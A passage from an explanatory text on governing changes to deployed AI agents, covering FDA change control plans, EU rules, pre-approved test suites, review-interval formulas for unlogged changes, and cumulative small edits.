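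The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way of dealing with this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three things in the plan:

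- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the performance each change must achieve and how the update will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission if it follows the protocol. For example, a plan for software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new data, as long as the retrained version raises fewer false alarms and still detects as many real emergencies. The plan would not allow the manufacturer to start selling the software for diagnosing a different disease.

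The EU AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system needs no new assessment if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment.

The refund shop could agree in advance that staff may edit the wording of the agent's replies. Before each edit takes effect, the agent would have to handle 200 stored cases with the new wording, checking eligibility and paying the right amount every time. This test would almost certainly have stopped the colleague's shortened instructions. If the agent handled all 200 cases correctly, the shop could be 95% confident that its fault rate was no higher than about 1.5%, provided that the stored cases resemble the real ones and the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

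The plan needs as much scrutiny as any change it covers, because a weak test would let through one bad edit after another. It also works best for narrow changes. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. A vendor's new general-purpose model is too broad, because it may change how the agent reads photographs, follows instructions and uses tools all at once. A plan also shouldn't cover higher payment limits or new powers to delete data.

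### Changes nobody logs

A list of triggers is clear, and an auditor can check whether a review followed each logged change. Its main weakness is that some changes are never logged. At micro1, the interviewing agent's reliability changed about as much in periods with no logged release as it did across releases.

The calendar has to catch what the list misses. The earlier formula for sudden faults, √(2c / (r × d)), balances the cost of a review, c, against r faults a day that each cost d a day. Let u be the share of faults that come from changes nobody logs. If a triggered review catches every other fault immediately, the regular reviews only have to deal with the remaining u × r faults a day, so

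best interval = √(2c / (u × r × d)).

With the earlier figures, the interval between routine reviews was 3.2 days without triggers. It rises to 4.5 days if half of the faults come from unlogged changes, and to 10 days if a tenth do. A good log therefore makes many routine reviews unnecessary, though the triggered reviews also take time.

Trusting an incomplete log is expensive. If the operator assumes that a tenth of faults are unlogged when the true share is half, she will review every 10 days instead of every 4.5, and regular reviews and growing losses will together cost $120 a day instead of $89. She can estimate the unlogged share, u, by checking whether any log entry explains each fault that a regular review finds. At micro1 the share may have been close to 1, in which case triggers based on its release log would have justified almost no increase in the time between regular reviews.

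Automation can lower u. A program can compare the agent's running configuration with the approved one every hour, and a cheap test can detect some of the model changes that vendors don't announce. Neither will detect a change in what customers send, such as convincing fake photographs. The 2011 bank guidance addressed this by asking banks to keep checking whether changes in clients, products or markets had made a model unsuitable.

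### Small changes that add up

A trigger with a threshold can also fail even when every change is recorded. Suppose the shop reviews any edit that raises the share of faulty refunds by more than one percentage point. Ten edits that each add half a point would raise it by five points without a review. This could happen by accident, or because someone splits a large change into small ones to avoid the delay of a review.

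The remedy is to compare the agent with the last fully reviewed version instead of yesterday's. The third of those edits would then trigger a review, because the total increase would be 1.5 points. EU insurance rules apply the same idea to insurers that calculate their required capital with their own models. An insurer's policy on model changes must define when a combination of minor changes counts as a major one, and major changes need the supervisor's approval.

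Comparing against the older version also makes the change easier to measure. If scores vary as much as those of Zara's interviews, and reviewers want a standard error half the size of the difference they are measuring, they would need to score about 2,500 interviews from each of two versions to measure a difference of 0.05. If four such changes had all moved scores in the same direction, the total difference would be 0.20, and about 160 interviews from each version would be enough.

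Small changes can also push in different directions. If each is as likely to help as to harm, they partly cancel out, as in the drift model, and it would typically take sixteen changes of 0.05 to reach 0.20. An operator rarely knows which pattern applies, and whatever score she uses will leave out some harmful effects. She can therefore also limit the number of changes between reviews, for example by reviewing the full configuration after every tenth edit, however minor the edits seem. At one edit a week, this adds about five reviews a year.
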